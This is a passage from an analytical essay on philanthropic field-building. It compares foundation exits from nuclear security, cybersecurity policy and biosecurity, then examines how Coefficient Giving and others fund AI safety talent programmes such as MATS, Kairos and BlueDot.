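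A year later Donald Trump won the presidency, and the United States went on to leave the Iran nuclear deal and two arms-control treaties. In 2017, MacArthur's board approved shifting money towards protecting the existing agreements. *Nuclear Challenges*, an outside evaluation by ORS Impact (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020), notes that MacArthur did not significantly change the results it expected. The opportunities had become mostly "palliative", meaning they could slow a decline, but the programme still aimed for a global agreement by 2030.

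Gienapp and colleagues examined 228 grants to 88 organisations. They found that grantees had produced many credible policy ideas, kept unofficial talks between rival governments going, and contributed to a few national decisions, including the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and American research into running naval submarines on uranium unsuitable for bombs. But the system of nuclear agreements was considerably weaker than when the programme began, and they saw no clear "line of sight" from the grants to a stable system by 2025 or a global agreement by 2030.

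They offered several possible explanations, including the hostile political climate, gaps in the data and weaknesses in MacArthur's theory of how research and dialogue would lead to treaties. They didn't choose one. They also listed opportunities for further grants, such as Japan's stated commitment to dispose of its plutonium.

The MacArthur Foundation decided to leave because it "did not see a line of sight" to its goals in the time available, according to its *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*. The foundation also had a new president, so the evaluation may not have been the only cause.

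Failure to reach such an ambitious goal is weak evidence about whether the grants were good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a global agreement had a 3% chance if the grants were useless and a 5% chance if they were good. A funder who initially thought the two equally likely should, after the deadline passed with no agreement, lower the probability that the grants were good from 50% to 49.5%. Yet if they were good, the $100 million would have raised the chance of an agreement by two percentage points, which is worth paying for anyone who values the agreement at more than $5 billion. The evaluators' evidence on intermediate steps is more informative, but it covers only one route to one goal. Another funder with a more modest aim, such as keeping American and Russian experts talking, could read the same evaluation as a reason to give.

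Some funders did step in, though not on MacArthur's scale. The Hewlett Foundation had already closed its Nuclear Security Initiative, which ran from 2008 to 2014 according to ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015). That left MacArthur by far the largest foundation in the field. By its own estimate, it supplied about 45% of philanthropic money for independent nuclear groups. To ease its exit, it gave a final $30 million over three years. Toma's *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (June 2022) forecast that a gap of around $5 million a year would remain after allowing for new donors like Longview, which also funds AI safety. MacArthur's last grants were about $10 million a year, so the forecast implies that new money would cover perhaps half of them, and a much smaller part of what MacArthur had spent before.

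MacArthur gave $12.8 million of its final nuclear funding to ten organisations it considered the field's foundations, partly to give them time to find other donors. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that nearly half of the ten found any replacement funding. The evaluators rated this "good progress", the top mark on their scale, although most of the ten doubted that they could carry on as before. In early 2024, grantees told Inside Philanthropy, for its article *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*, that nuclear security was suffering more than the other fields MacArthur was leaving because it had so few other funders.

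The funder spent $5.5 million of its final money on bringing new kinds of people into the field. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined were the first to leave, because of poor working conditions and a lack of funding. When a field's main funder is about to leave, much of the money spent on recruiting people can be wasted.

### Cybersecurity policy: a planned exit

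In 2014, the year it ended its nuclear grants and wound down its charity information programme, the Hewlett Foundation began a third experiment, in cybersecurity policy. Governments and companies were spending heavily on cybersecurity but distrusted each other, and few people understood both the technology and the policy. Hewlett gave $15 million each to MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, to train people in both. It later funded think tanks and training for journalists.

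The Hewlett Foundation initially committed five years of funding and paid a consultancy to assess the programme early, in 2016. It renewed the initiative in 2017 but changed its approach to think tanks, replacing small grants to many organisations with larger, longer and more flexible grants to a few. This is nearly the opposite of the approach Teles admired, in which funders spread their bets.

The final evaluation, Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023), describes a stronger and better-connected field. Enrolment in cyber policy courses had risen at the universities Hewlett funded, and other universities had started courses. But employers' demand for graduates was still low, and the split between technical and policy experts persisted. The evaluators expected the university programmes to survive Hewlett's departure but couldn't tell whether the think tanks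 would. That makes sense, since universities have students and other income to sustain a programme, while think tanks often depend on the next grant.

Most of this evidence comes from interviews with grantees, Hewlett's staff and consultants, and other funders. Many of them had received Hewlett's money, and nobody had a comparison field that Hewlett didn't fund. In *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, the Hewlett Foundation says it is sure that its grants were indispensable but admits that it can't easily prove it. It concludes that it both created interest in cyber policy and benefited from interest that arose independently. Ransomware and foreign hacking would have drawn people to the subject anyway.

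Hewlett also judged its programme by an easier standard than MacArthur's, asking whether a field existed rather than whether the world had changed. MacArthur's grantees would have done reasonably well by Hewlett's standard, since they had policy ideas and access to officials. Hewlett would have struggled by MacArthur's, because the FBI recorded nearly 1,200 ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure in 2023, the initiative's last year, according to IT Brew's *Craigslist's Craig Newmark pledges an additional $200 million in cybersecurity donations* (2024). A funder who concludes from the two evaluations that cyber grants work better than nuclear ones is mostly comparing the goals that Hewlett and MacArthur chose.

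Hewlett had planned from the start to leave and hoped that other funders would take over. In 2018, Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats* found that none of comparable size had joined it. Some of Informing Change's interviewees blamed Hewlett's large early grants, which may have made other foundations feel unnecessary, and thought more would have joined if Hewlett had approached them as partners from the beginning. But the evaluators also heard that few foundations will risk money on results so uncertain and hard to measure, so somebody had to go first. The lack of other large funders in 2018 is consistent with both explanations.

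Hewlett tried to recruit other funders. It organised an open letter in favour of giving to cybersecurity with the Gula Tech Foundation and Craig Newmark, the founder of Craigslist. Thirty organisations and individuals signed, though R Street Institute's *A push for cybersecurity philanthropic giving launches* notes that some signatories stood to benefit. Craig Newmark Philanthropies pledged more than $50 million in 2022, and Newmark had pledged a further $200 million by late 2024.

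Those pledges add up to more than Hewlett's whole initiative, but the money mostly pays for different things. Newmark's "cyber civil defense" programme mainly supports groups that protect and educate the public, such as Consumer Reports and the Global Cyber Alliance. Some policy organisations benefit too. The Institute for Security and Technology (2025), a think tank that works on ransomware and other risks, announced that Newmark had renewed its support. But hardly any of the $250 million that cybersecurity has attracted might be available for a think tank's work on international norms for cyberattacks.

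### Biosecurity: out in 2010, back on a larger scale

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation began funding biosecurity in 2000, the year before someone posted anthrax to American journalists and politicians. The foundation says its programme helped develop the US government's emergency-preparedness website, Ready.gov, and paid for Interpol to train police worldwide to prevent bioterrorism. It also supported the research centre that is now the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, and the Fink Committee, which advised scientists on how to handle research that others could misuse.

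Sloan cites as evidence of success a rise of more than 2,000% in the US government's biodefence funding between 2000 and 2010, but the anthrax attacks and 11 September surely account for most of it. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013), Olsiewski, who directed the programme, makes smaller, more specific claims that are easier to believe. She says Sloan's work was part of the reason the government issued guidance on tracking sales of dangerous DNA, and that it helped get the FBI involved with amateur biologists.

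Sloan stopped in 2010 because it usually funds a subject for ten years and then moves on. The Carnegie Corporation (2009), which had by then invested over $11.5 million in work on biological weapons, and MacArthur also left. Olsiewski thought the danger was no lower in 2013 than in 2001, but years without a major attack had removed the political pressure to spend money on it.

By 2013, three foundations had funded biosecurity and left the field. GiveWell asked about this, and its interview notes record that Sloan's exit followed a general rule and that many of the groups Sloan had funded were still at work. A new funder that had not asked could have taken the three exits as informed judgements that the work was not worth funding. Alexander Berger, one of the two interviewers, went on to lead Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* now lists more than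 140 grants worth over $260 million, about six times what Sloan spent.

The interview was only one step in that decision, and Covid-19 later gave everyone a reason to care about pandemics. But the case shows that one funder's exit needn't permanently deter the next, at least if the next can find out why the first one left. It also shows the value of organisations that outlast their first funder, because Coefficient could start with an existing research community, including people Sloan had supported for years.

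### Timing and missing pieces

In several of these cases, the funder paid for years of work before an outside event made it useful. Sloan's grantees had been studying biological attacks for a year when one happened, and the bioethicists already had institutes when the courts needed advice. Free-market economists began organising in 1938 but had little influence on policy until the 1970s, when high inflation and unemployment discredited their rivals. An evaluation in 1965 would have found many conferences and few results. Conditions instead worsened for MacArthur's programme, which began when governments were cooperating on nuclear material and continued into a period when they were abandoning agreements.

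If a field's value depends on such events, funders should expect most evaluations to disappoint, including those of good programmes. But bad timing could also be used to excuse bad programmes, so a funder can check whether the field is at least becoming readier to act. The Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for nonprofits, provides a framework for this in *Field Building for Population-Level Change* (Farnham, Nothmann and colleagues, 2020), based on a study of more than 35 fields and interviews with over 30 of their leaders. The report describes three phases. In the "emerging" phase, progress is scattered. In the "forming" phase, organisations coordinate and results become more consistent. In the "evolving and sustaining" phase, the field can solve much of its problem and adapt when conditions change.

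Funders can use Bridgespan's framework to assess how developed a field is. It covers five things: the field's knowledge, the people and organisations in it, how far they share an agenda, the infrastructure that connects them, and the field's resources. Farnham and colleagues found that these tend to mature together, so a field that is strong in some and weak in others is worth investigating. In nuclear security, for example, MacArthur's last evaluation, which used an earlier version of the framework, found a vast body of knowledge but no shared identity, little public support, and the same leaders as decades before. More research papers would have added knowledge, which the field already had. In cybersecurity policy, universities were producing graduates faster than employers wanted them, so a funder entering the field after Hewlett might do more good by creating jobs than by paying for another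 degree course.

A funder could examine AI safety in the same way. If fellowships are turning out more junior researchers than organisations can absorb, the framework would suggest funding mentors, managers and new employers. But it can't show how much of a field's progress any funder caused. Farnham and colleagues also limit it to efforts at social change and exclude academic disciplines, and AI safety is partly an academic discipline. They find that successful funders often commit for at least a decade. Hewlett and Sloan did. MacArthur had funded nuclear work for three decades, but it gave its Big Bet only about five years before deciding to wind it down.

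### Why there are so few cases

These histories are a poor sample of philanthropists' attempts to build fields. Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because someone had written good histories of them, and historians seldom write about a field that never formed. He drew some candidates from a list linked to a post called "Philanthropy's Success Stories". Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* lists nine other case studies that the organisation commissioned, on subjects such as marriage equality and the Affordable Care Act, and most concern campaigns that won or organisations that lasted.

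The three programmes on catastrophic risk are subject to a different selection effect. Each belonged to a large, old foundation that could afford to spend tens of millions of dollars and to document the results. The foundations chose the evaluators, set their questions and published the reports. A small donor who spent $500,000 on a failed fellowship in 2005 would probably have left no record, and most AI safety programmes that have closed were nearer that size.

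The cases also can't show how often an exit discourages other funders, or whether a critical evaluation discourages them more than a scheduled exit does. Sloan and Hewlett both left on a schedule, and other funders supported their fields afterward. Biosecurity got a larger funder in Coefficient, which had its own reasons to care about pandemics. Cybersecurity got one with different interests in Newmark, who was already giving to the field before Hewlett left. MacArthur left nuclear security after a critical evaluation and was only partially replaced, but other foundations had been leaving the field for years before that.

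A researcher could build a better sample from Sloan's programmes. Sloan funds most subjects for ten years and then stops, so it must have a list of every programme it has started, including the forgotten ones. The researcher could check every field on that list five years after the funding ended and count how many had found another funder.

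## What makes a plan and a team persuasive?

Coefficient Giving has made large and growing grants to MATS, Kairos and BlueDot, three field-building organisations. It has published few reasons for these grants, so the best clue to what persuaded it is each organisation's record at the time of each grant.

### MATS

Stanford students started MATS while studying full-time. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, first supported it in November 2021, around the time of its first cohort. It gave about $1 million for the second cohort in April 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, and about $3.6 million for the third in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. MATS didn't yet receive grants in its own name. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2022) lists $2.05 million of the $3.6 million as going to a charity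 that does administration for research groups. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* (2022) lists the other $1.54 million, which went to the organisation whose own coaching for newcomers later ran out of money.

Open Philanthropy more than tripled its support in seven months. The first participants had then been out of the programme for less than a year, so few career results can have been available. But a funder could see that established researchers such as John Wentworth had agreed to mentor and that the organisers had run two cohorts, and could read what the participants had written.

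The leadership changed at about the same time. Ryan Kidd had taken part in the first cohort after a physics PhD in Queensland. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, he sent one of the organisers a document on how he would improve the programme, and they invited him to join. He and Christian Smith have led MATS since late 2022, and MATS now lists them as chief executive and chief operating officer. Kidd had little management experience, but he had helped run an effective altruism group at his university, knew the programme from the inside, and had set out how he would improve it.

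Open Philanthropy continued to fund one cohort at a time through 2023, which let it reconsider about every six months. It reported giving at least $1.2 million for the fourth cohort, and Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2023) lists at least $2.6 million in November 2023. In May and June 2024, Open Philanthropy funded two cohorts at once. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* (2024) lists $2.4 million of this funding, and Good Ventures' *MATS Research* (2024) lists $3.4 million. The $3.4 million went directly to MATS, which by then had its own organisation.

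Asya asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, what he thought of the programmes that Coefficient's field-building team funds. Shlegeris said that MATS and Redwood represented two philosophies for getting more safety research done, and that it was very unclear which had worked better. He added that any heuristic against working on MATS early "seems to have gotten wrecked by posterity". This is a real concession from the head of Redwood, although Redwood has hired from MATS. But one success doesn't show that the heuristic was bad. A funder who had refused every student-run research programme in 2021 would have missed MATS but might have been right about all the others.

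### Kairos

Kairos started in 2024 with two programmes that other people had designed. It took over SPAR, the remote mentorship programme, which was then in its fifth round. It also took over a Centre for Effective Altruism scheme, then in its second round, that paired organisers of university AI safety groups with mentors.

About a year later, Open Philanthropy closed its own funding for these university groups and handed the work to Kairos. It said it chose Kairos for "a strong team" and a substantive record of supporting organisers. The funder had wanted to pass on its small-grants programmes for some time, but hadn't seen a clear candidate for this one.

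The handover limited how much Kairos could get wrong. Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* promised a similar funding bar and similar amounts of money. Each group would get $500 initially, then more once its organisers had drafted a budget with their mentors. Most groups would spend the money through a card with a spending cap.

Kairos (2026) then announced a far larger commitment, $50 million from Coefficient over two years. It had 12 staff at the time, up from three in January. It could point to growth in the number of group organisers it supported, from 15 a semester to over 100, and to fivefold growth in SPAR. According to Kairos, SPAR's autumn 2025 round had 309 participants in 55 countries, and when it announced the funding it expected to accept well over 500 for the current round.

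Kairos also counted about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at AI safety organisations after its programmes. An AI agent searched for past participants, and staff checked each match by hand. Kairos admits that it is harder to know how many would have taken such jobs anyway, but says that many of the 80 had not been through any other organisation's programmes.

Simple extrapolation from these results can't justify $50 million. If Kairos spent it all on bringing people into the field at $100,000 each, it would need 500 people in two years, six times as many as it found from all its earlier rounds. Some of the money will go to new projects that a head count wouldn't capture, including an incubator for new organisations. Coefficient was paying mostly for what it thought this team could do next. It also helped write the plan, and Kairos thanks its grantmakers for "substantially shaping the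 strategy".

Kairos openly said it had changed its mind. It had stuck to a few large programmes and now said that passing up smaller, short-lived opportunities had been a mistake. It had also expected its most promising participants to need one to three years before they did useful work, and now thought five to nine months was closer. One commenter warned that Kairos was taking on too many new directions at once and probably overestimated how clear success would be in each. Another advised it to be ready to fire people if it grew too fast.

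### BlueDot

BlueDot's founders had also run courses before they had an organisation. BlueDot Impact's *About us* traces the organisation back to reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. Open Philanthropy reported giving some support in June 2022 and then £300,000 (about $390,000) in July 2023.

BlueDot Impact's *Case for support* asked for $5 million in 2024, to last until 2026. It offered donors parts of different sizes:

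- one gift of more than $2 million to expand the organisation
- two or three gifts of $700,000 to $1 million, each paying for one course for a year
- three to five gifts of $200,000 to $400,000, each paying for one round of a course with 400 students

Its main evidence was the number of people from the 2022 course who now worked in AI safety, with no estimate of how many would have done so without the course.

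BlueDot reports raising $5 million that year. Nearly all of it seems to have come from one two-year grant of $4.98 million, described in Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* (2024). So the smaller parts may have made the budget easier to understand, but they don't seem to have attracted many other donors. Open Philanthropy later reduced the grant by almost exactly half, to $2.47 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact* (2024), which would make sense if the next grant replaced the second year.

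Good Ventures records BlueDot's next grant as $25.6 million over three years, which accounts for the $25 million BlueDot says it raised in 2025. By late 2026, BlueDot had a staff of 20 and had raised $71 million in total, some of which it gives out as grants.

By then, BlueDot had beaten the first forecast in its appeal. It had expected to train about 3,000 people in 2024 and reports training 3,500. A funder could see that the team had delivered the growth it promised, though it was too early to know what most of those students would go on to do.

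### What the refused projects lacked

The obvious lessons from these histories are to choose a clear audience, show results early, divide the budget, have a leader funders trust on the subject, and explain what went wrong last time. But Arkose and AI Safety Camp did several of these things and still struggled.

| Feature | MATS, Kairos and BlueDot | Arkose | AI Safety Camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined audience | Clear for MATS and Kairos, looser for BlueDot | Experienced machine-learning professionals | Newcomers of many kinds |
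| Early results that a funder can check | Completed rounds, growth, alumni in jobs | Number of calls, predictions on feedback forms | Alumni in jobs, outside evaluation |
| Separately fundable parts | By cohort at MATS, by course at BlueDot | One year's budget of $200,000 | Basic costs first, stipends last |
| Leader trusted on the subject | Apparently, judging by the grants | Unknown | Openly disputed |
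| Account of past problems | Yes at Kairos; Kidd's document at MATS | Yes for the Hub, but no clear reason for later refusals | Replies to critics, partly convincing |

A clear audience isn't enough to persuade funders, since Arkose had one of the clearest. BlueDot wanted to reach "influential decision-makers" but trained people from 120 countries through open online courses, and funders didn't penalize it for being vague. Publishing better evidence isn't enough either. AI Safety Camp had an independent evaluation before it asked for money in 2024. MATS got its first big funding increase before it could have had much evidence on careers.

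Dividing the budget may matter more when many small donors are paying. AI Safety Camp survived partly because $40,000 was enough to run a basic edition. Paying by the cohort also lets a large funder stop after six months without breaking a promise.

It is hard to test whether an account of past problems persuades funders, because none of the three large grantees was reviving a failed project. Arkose's narrower plan was a sensible response to the mixed record of the AI Safety Field Building Hub. The plan was enough to keep Arkose running for at least eighteen months, but no funder renewed its support. Zunino and colleagues found that an account of bad luck didn't win investors back, which suggests that an account of past problems should show skill, as Kidd's document did.

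Trust in the leader separates the successful cases from AI Safety Camp better than any other feature in the table, but it is also the feature for which cause and effect are easiest to confuse. The grants are the main evidence that Coefficient trusted these leaders, and years of successful rounds would have increased its trust. The leader doesn't have to be a researcher. Rachel Weinberg spent a semester studying AI safety, decided against research, and helped with one conference and ran another. She then founded The Curve, an AI conference that Coefficient has funded.

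Coefficient could also watch all three large grantees at work before it paid for them to expand. MATS had already worked under several small grants and BlueDot under two, and Kairos's programmes were already running. A team without that history needs another way to show what it can do.

### What funders say they look for

A 2022 post by Bergal and Zabel set out Open Philanthropy's criteria for people who run student groups. Asya Bergal, who wrote that part, listed the four qualities that counted most. Organisers should be open-minded and care about what is true, and they should understand their group's subject well or know the limits of their understanding. They should also have enough social skill not to put people off, and care about the group.

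Ambition, friendliness and good judgement about what the group should do were only "nice-to-have". Asya thought an ambitious organiser with a weak grasp of the subject could be riskier than an unambitious one, because the ambitious one would misrepresent important ideas to more people. When a commenter asked whether it would be better to make organisers more ambitious or more truth-seeking, Asya said truth-seeking was clearly better.

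These criteria are nearly all about the person. Zabel's part of the post helps explain why. The results of running a group are hard to measure, and the team had limited time to check on anyone. A funder that can't assess an organiser's work by its results has to give more weight to the organiser's motives and judgement. By the time of the post, the team had offered money to 47 of the 78 organisers it had evaluated (60%).

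Asya's later advice puts more weight on getting things done. In 2026, Asya thought people who run programmes and events most need to be entrepreneurial, socially skilled and good at operations, while people who write or make videos most need to communicate well. The two lists describe different jobs, so they don't prove that Coefficient's preferences have changed.

The 2022 post set a higher standard for anyone who wanted to advise or fund many student groups, because bad advice could harm all of them. Such teams would probably be told to prove themselves on a small scale first, which is roughly what Kairos did.

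Open Philanthropy also offered planning grants, which paid someone for up to three months to test an idea without committing to it. The first application was a project description of under 750 words, and one person could send in several ideas. In the first year of this call, Open Philanthropy received 70 relevant applications. It funded 25, rejected 28 and referred 15 to other funds. It said it was short of good applications, not money.

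A planning grant can make it worth considering a project that a funder would otherwise refuse. Suppose a programme costs $1 million, has a 30% chance of working, and is worth $2 million to the funder if it works. Funding it outright loses $400,000 on average. Now suppose a $50,000 trial goes well for 80% of the programmes that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't. It goes well in 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of cases, and a programme that passes has a 63% chance of working. A funder who pays for the full programme only after a good trial can expect

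0.24 × $2,000,000 − 0.38 × $1,000,000 − $50,000 = $50,000.

So the funder makes a small gain instead of a large loss. If the trial is less informative, so that 60% of good programmes and 40% of bad ones pass, a programme that passes still has only a 39% chance of working. That programme isn't worth $1 million, and the funder has wasted the trial.

Three months is long enough to find out whether a team can recruit participants and run a good workshop, but too short to see whether participants change careers. A planning grant should therefore help most when the funder likes the idea but doubts the team. If funders doubted that Arkose's calls changed anyone's work, a planning grant would have done little for it, because Arkose had already shown that it could arrange hundreds of calls.

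BlueDot uses simpler criteria for its own small grants. According to BlueDot Impact's *We’ve given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, applicants need concrete work in progress, a specific cost that is holding it up, and a reason to think the work matters. These criteria are mostly about the project, which makes sense for a grant of a few thousand dollars that BlueDot aims to decide on in about five working days.

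### Does the team count for more than the plan?

Investors in start-ups choose mostly on the basis of the team. *Attracting Early-Stage Investors*, by Shai Bernstein, Arthur Korteweg and Kevin Laws, reports a 2013 experiment on AngelList, a website where start-ups look for money. The researchers sent roughly 17,000 emails about 21 start-ups to some 4,500 investors. The emails randomly showed or left out information about the founders' backgrounds, the company's progress so far and its existing investors. Information about the founders made investors about 13% more likely to click through to the company's profile. The other two kinds of information made no clear difference on average.

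*How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?* (Gompers et al., 2020) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. Ninety-five per cent of the firms called the management team an important factor in choosing investments, and 47% called it the most important. Another 37% said the most important factor was something about the business, such as its product or market.

A click commits an investor to nothing, and a survey shows only what investors believe they do. Neither study compares good teams that have weak plans with weak teams that have good ones. Start-ups learn quickly when a plan is failing, because customers don't buy, and a good team can then change course. A field-builder, however, might run a useless course for years and still be praised for it. A good team is therefore a weaker safeguard against a bad plan in field-building than in business.

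About 100 student groups in the field run versions of BlueDot's courses, so they share much of the same plan and can be roughly compared. Zabel found that the number of promising people who credited their group varied a lot between universities, even among the top ones. She took this to mean that moderate differences between organisers have large effects. That may be right, but the universities also differ in their students and in how many researchers work nearby. Luck would also produce some of the variation. If an average of four survey respondents credited each group, counts from one to eight would be unremarkable even if every group were equally good.

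The team matters a great deal to Coefficient Giving, which wrote in 2026: "When we believe in a team, we want to fund them generously". It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after their first conversation, when the institute had no results to show. The plan at least suited its founder, since other mathematicians have good reason to listen to a Fields medallist.

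A 2026 proposal would have funders judge projects and people separately. At present, an applicant has to spot a gap in the field, design a project to fill it and offer to lead that project. People who are good at one of these may be bad at the others, and a funder who turns down the applicant usually loses the idea as well.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, already accepts ideas from people who don't intend to carry them out. It does this through the Launch Sequence, an open call for projects to prepare the world for advanced AI. If the institute chooses an idea, its staff help turn it into a detailed plan, publish the plan, introduce the author to funders and help find someone to lead the project. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and $1,000 for shorter ideas. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, wants to employ people full-time to find neglected problems and prepare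 projects for others to lead.

Active grantmaking also begins with the project. But according to Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, once its staff have found a founder, they reshape the project around that person's strengths and views. This limits how far anyone can judge a plan separately from its leader, even when the funder starts with its own plan.

Finding a leader also takes a lot of work. Coefficient Giving says it closed one of its open calls to free up staff for active grantmaking. Its 2026 campaign to find founders, *Project Tailwind*, uses talent scouts, pitch days and rewards for successful referrals. BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* takes a similar approach, starting with the idea of stockpiling protective equipment for pandemics and then recruiting people to build the stockpiles.

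MATS and Kairos are encouraging examples of people carrying out plans they didn't devise. Kidd took over MATS, which students had started, and Kairos began with two programmes that others had built. These programmes were already running, so Kidd and Kairos could see what worked and whom it attracted. A stranger who picks up a published proposal has much less to go on, and a funder has no earlier rounds by which to judge the stranger or the plan.

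### Trust and narrow networks

While recruiting grantmakers for Coefficient, Muehlhauser named four colleagues it had hired straight out of university or around graduate school. A commenter pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. Someone from a less famous university might reasonably conclude that the invitation wasn't meant for them.

The four were grantmakers, not applicants, but they choose whom to fund, and people find it easier to judge someone whose background resembles their own. Personal contact also matters in Asya's account of how people entered the field. Max Nadeau joined the AI safety community at Harvard, went to a workshop in the Bay Area and took an internship at Redwood. There he got to know Ajeya Cotra, who offered him a job at Open Philanthropy when he graduated. Kidd says a workshop in Berkeley introduced him to leading experts and funders, and that this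 helped him expand MATS. Asya calls these stories cherry-picked, so they don't show how common such routes are.

A funder that relies on its network can miss good people without noticing. Suppose 100 people could each run an excellent programme, and the funder's staff know 20 of them. If the staff recognise the ability of 15 people they know and 8 they don't, and fund all 23, about two-thirds of the people they fund will come from their network, which contains only a fifth of the talent. Everyone they fund will do well, so the results won't reveal the people they missed. For the same reason, the record of MATS, Kairos and BlueDot can't show whether funders missed other good people.

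Funders can reasonably reply that knowing someone gives them real information, especially when results take years, and that a stranger's application may leave out the kind of problem Linch described. The 2022 criteria for student organisers were also deliberately looser in places far from the existing community. Asya reasoned that simply making people aware of the ideas would do more good there, that a better organiser was less likely to come along soon, and that a weak one would have less effect on the wider community's culture.

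Kidd's career supports both sides. He was studying in Queensland, and two research organisations had rejected him, before an online reading group run by MATS led to a place in the MATS research programme. He got in as an outsider, but he had to reach Berkeley before he met the people who could fund his plans.

Referral rewards and talent scouts won't help strangers get funded if the scouts mostly know the same people as the grantmakers. A funder could check whether it is too hard on strangers by looking at the projects it barely chose to fund. If those run by strangers later do better than those run by people its staff already knew, it has probably been holding strangers to a higher standard.

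Small grants are a cheap way to get to know more people. BlueDot Impact now offers up to $20,000 to run a project or test an idea, and $20,000 to $200,000 to start something larger. When it described its criteria for the smaller grants, it invited applications only from members of its own community, which includes anyone who has taken one of its free online courses.

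## Have funders expanded their spending, and on what?

Coefficient Giving's field-building team gave away nearly nine times as much in 2025 as it committed in 2019. In the table, the team's early figures come from Claire Zabel's 2022 update, and its 2025 figure comes from *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The last column shows the combined total that Coefficient Giving published in September 2026 for technical AI safety, security and field-building.

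| Year | Field-building team | Technical safety, security and field-building combined |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about $17M | no figure |
| 2020 | about $26M | no figure |
| 2021 | about $60M | no figure |
| 2022, up to March | over $65M | no figure |
| 2024 | no figure | $168M |
| 2025 | over $150M | $351M |
| 2026 | no figure | over $1B expected |

The team's earlier and later figures cover different work. In 2022 it was still the "Longtermist EA Movement-Building" team, and it looked for people who might work on any problem that mattered for the far future. Zabel said that if the team found the right people, it might spend tens of millions more on things including AI safety courses and student groups. By 2026, Asya described the team as "mostly focused on AI".

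Spending on AI field-building has therefore probably grown faster than the team's total. If AI made up a third of the team's spending in 2021 and nine-tenths in 2025, AI field-building would have grown from $20 million to $135 million, nearly sevenfold, while the total grew two and a half times. If AI's share in 2021 was already two-thirds, AI field-building would have grown about 3.4-fold.

Multi-year grants also distort the yearly figures. Zabel's figures are commitments, and the 2022 figure included some unusually large grants whose terms the team hadn't settled. If the 2025 figure also counts commitments, BlueDot's three-year, $25.6 million grant makes up about a sixth of it.

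The combined total has grown much faster. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, as much as in all of 2025. According to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), it directed just over $1 billion to all its causes in 2025. A year later, it expected to commit that much to AI safety alone.

It is less clear how much of the new money is for field-building. If all the team's grants count towards the combined total, they made up about 43% of it in 2025, and the same share of $1 billion would be $430 million. The share for 2026 is probably lower, because some of the largest new grants are for research. Resolution got $160 million, and Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Kairos's $50 million grant is very large for field-building, but it is less than a third the size of Resolution's.

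### Bigger grants to bigger organisations

Asya says the team's biggest grantees are MATS, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Constellation, BlueDot, LISA (a shared office in London), the Tarbell Center (which trains journalists to cover AI), 80,000 Hours, FAR.AI's events and several university groups. Most of them run fellowships, courses, conferences or offices. Grants have also become larger. Coefficient made most of its grants of over $20 million for catastrophic risks (including AI and biosecurity) in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

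Coefficient's grants to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that also runs conferences and workshops, show how hard it is to separate field-building from research. In April 2024, FAR.AI received $1.8 million over two years for events and outreach (Longterm Wiki, *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2024)*). A September 2025 grant of $28.7 million over three years mainly pays for a larger technical research team, but also for a new internship and fellowship programme (Longterm Wiki, *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*). Coefficient filed the first grant under field-building and the second under AI risk, so its field-building total may leave out the new fellowship.

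*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) covers commitments made in 2025 and thanks Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If the total includes the September grant, Coefficient supplied most of the money, so the funding was probably less widely spread than the title suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $919,000, but FAR.AI could collect $719,000 of that only by raising matching donations.

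Coefficient Giving has cut back on the small grants it makes directly. It ended its stipends for undergraduate organisers and passed student groups to Kairos and career-change grants to BlueDot. It also closed its open call for AI governance to free up staff, according to its notice, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. In spring 2026, however, it was still advertising scholarships and support for group organisers.

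Much of this money still reaches individuals, but through other organisations. That makes sense for a funder short of staff, since Kairos can judge a $500 request from a student group with less effort than Coefficient can. But a student group that Kairos turns down now has fewer other funders to apply to.

Programmes for beginners can also struggle to attract large funders. In 2025, Apart Research, which helps technical people in more than 26 countries publish their first safety research, warned that its funding would end in June. It raised $135,000 on Manifund, including $100,000 from one regrantor, Richard Ngo. Gavin Leech, who gave $5,000, compared Apart with four other introductory programmes, including BlueDot and AI Safety Camp, and noted that three of the four also had trouble getting institutional money.

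### The case for more founders and staff

Asya wrote the March 2026 post because Coefficient was keener to fund field-building than people in AI safety were to do it. Its central claim is that many of the people larger organisations are only just hiring would achieve more by founding a field-building organisation, or by joining one early and helping set its strategy. Asya's examples of such employers include Apollo, Redwood, METR, GovAI and Anthropic's safety teams.

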